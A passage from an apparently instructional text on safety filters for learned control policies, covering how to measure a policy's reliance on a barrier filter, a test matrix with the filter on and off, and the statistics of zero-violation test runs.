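A filter with a valid barrier should stay if the machine can evaluate it in time. It takes little computation, and in every experiment above that tested the same policy with and without the filter, the policy did at least as well with it. Removing the filter makes sense when the machine can't measure h, or when coordinating the filter takes too long. Training the policy to need few corrections is worthwhile in both cases, because it reduces over-correction if the filter stays and collisions if it is removed.

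One can measure how much a policy would depend on a filter without letting the filter act. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) trained simulated cars to cross an intersection and computed the filter's correction at every step, but executed the unfiltered action. Their measure of correction size was 1.3% for the best policy trained with a barrier reward, 1.9% for the best with a penalty based on time to collision, and 10.0% for the best with a penalty based on distance. The cars' overall scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, respectively.

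The comparison favours the barrier reward, because that reward trains the policy on the same condition that the filter later checks. The measure also describes only the states that the unfiltered cars visited. An average can hide a few large corrections, so a designer should also look at the largest ones. But the method takes few resources and works on a real machine whenever the unfiltered policy is safe enough to run.

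The full test runs one finished policy from the same set of starting states under each condition:

| Condition | Purpose | If violations occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter on, noise off | Tests the system as deployed with a filter | Don't deploy |
| Filter on, noise on | Gives the filter worse proposals | Check the barrier, the model and the time step |
| Filter off, noise off | Tests the policy alone | Keep the filter |
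| Filter off, noise on | Shows how close to the limit the policy operates | Treat the policy as having little room for error |
| Shifted dynamics, filter on and off | Tests errors in the model | Increase the margin or retrain |
| Starts near the boundary, filter on and off | Tests states that ordinary runs rarely reach | Check the barrier first, then the policy |

The cart that aims behind the wall passes the first two tests but fails as soon as the filter is off. The absence of violations with the filter on is therefore no evidence that the designer can remove the filter. The designer should also compare returns across the conditions, since a policy can avoid all violations by hardly moving.

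Tests that start near the boundary must start inside the safe set, or no controller could pass them. Suppose the cart has momentum, can brake at 2 m/s², and starts 0.26 m from the wall, moving toward it at 1 m/s. It needs 0.25 m to stop, so the braking barrier counts this state as safe. If the brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, stopping takes 0.28 m, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.25 m/s even if the filter or the policy brakes fully from the start. The designer has to compute the barrier with the weaker brakes, which excludes this starting state. Tests that combine shifted dynamics with starts near the boundary reveal such errors much faster than ordinary runs do.

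### What zero violations show

Suppose a policy completes n independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate per run is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a violation | Highest rate not ruled out |
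| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

Kim notes that demonstrations of safe robots typically use between 10 and 100 trials. Even after passing 1,000 test runs, a cart that makes 200 trips a day could still hit the wall about once every two days. Showing that it crashes less than once in 10,000 trips takes 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible in simulation but rarely on hardware. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n after n runs with no violations, 4.7/n with one, and 6.3/n with two.

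The number n counts runs, not time steps, because consecutive steps are far from independent, and all the runs have to use the same policy. Gadipudi and colleagues report no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs, but these were split among 18 separately trained policies. With only 100 runs each, the test can't rule out a collision rate of 3% for any single policy. The limit would be 0.17% if all 1,800 runs had used the same one. A third of the runs also involved only one robot. On real drones, 17 of 18 flights succeeded, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24%.

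The limit also applies only to starting states and conditions like those in the test, so it no longer holds if deployment brings heavier loads or denser crowds. A designer who tests ten policies and picks the one without violations needs new runs for that policy, because it may have passed by chance. A policy changed to fix a failure also needs new runs, because the changed version hasn't been tested.

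With a filter in place, the safety proof covers every starting state in the safe set, so test runs only have to check the proof's assumptions: the size of the model error, the time each update takes, and whether the filter's optimization problem always has a solution. The designer can measure these at thousands of steps in each run, and a large model error or a long delay can appear in the log well before it causes a collision.
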